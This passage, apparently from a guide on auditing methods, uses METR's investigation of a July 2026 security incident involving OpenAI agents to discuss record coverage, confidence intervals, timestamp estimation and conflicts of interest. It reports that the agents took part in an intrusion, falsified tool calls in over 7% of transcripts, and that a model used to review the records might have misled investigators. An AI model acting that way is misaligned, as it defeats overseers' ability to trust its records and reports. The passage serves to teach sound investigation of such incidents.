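A real investigation faced many of the same problems under much worse conditions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July 2026 security incident involving agents run by OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to work out what the agents had done and why, without a formal rule to check.

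OpenAI first gave the auditors about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for terms that suggested the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, METR took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and tried to match each one to the transcript it came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the incident, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

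OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with one simple text search for the place where the agents exchanged messages. Some were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action and six to a likely agent, and failed to trace one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the message activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps.

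The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since the Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 is 94.6% to 99.8%. For 93 out of 100, the interval is 86% to 97%. However, METR separately estimated that resets of the agents' computing environments had lost 3% to 4% of the activity, which is consistent with the second claim. Neither figure covers messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, though METR believes there were few of those.

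The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test this method, METR hid known times and estimated them, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. METR warns that this test favours stretches with many known times and that other estimates could be hours off.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents searched the whole collection for twelve kinds of behaviour, and people checked selected passages. METR's description of the searches gives no measured sensitivity or specificity, so a reader can't correct the counts as the retailer's auditor corrected the rate for Rule C. METR reports that the agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also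 one of the models under investigation, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators.

METR is also open about the integrity of the records, estimating that agents falsified some tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts. It found no case of an agent successfully deleting or rewriting earlier entries, but it doesn't rule that out.

METR also discloses what could have influenced its report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR states at the top that, except where noted, these removals left out nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The retailer's auditor should disclose the same things,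 especially if the retailer pays for the audit and chooses which records to hand over.
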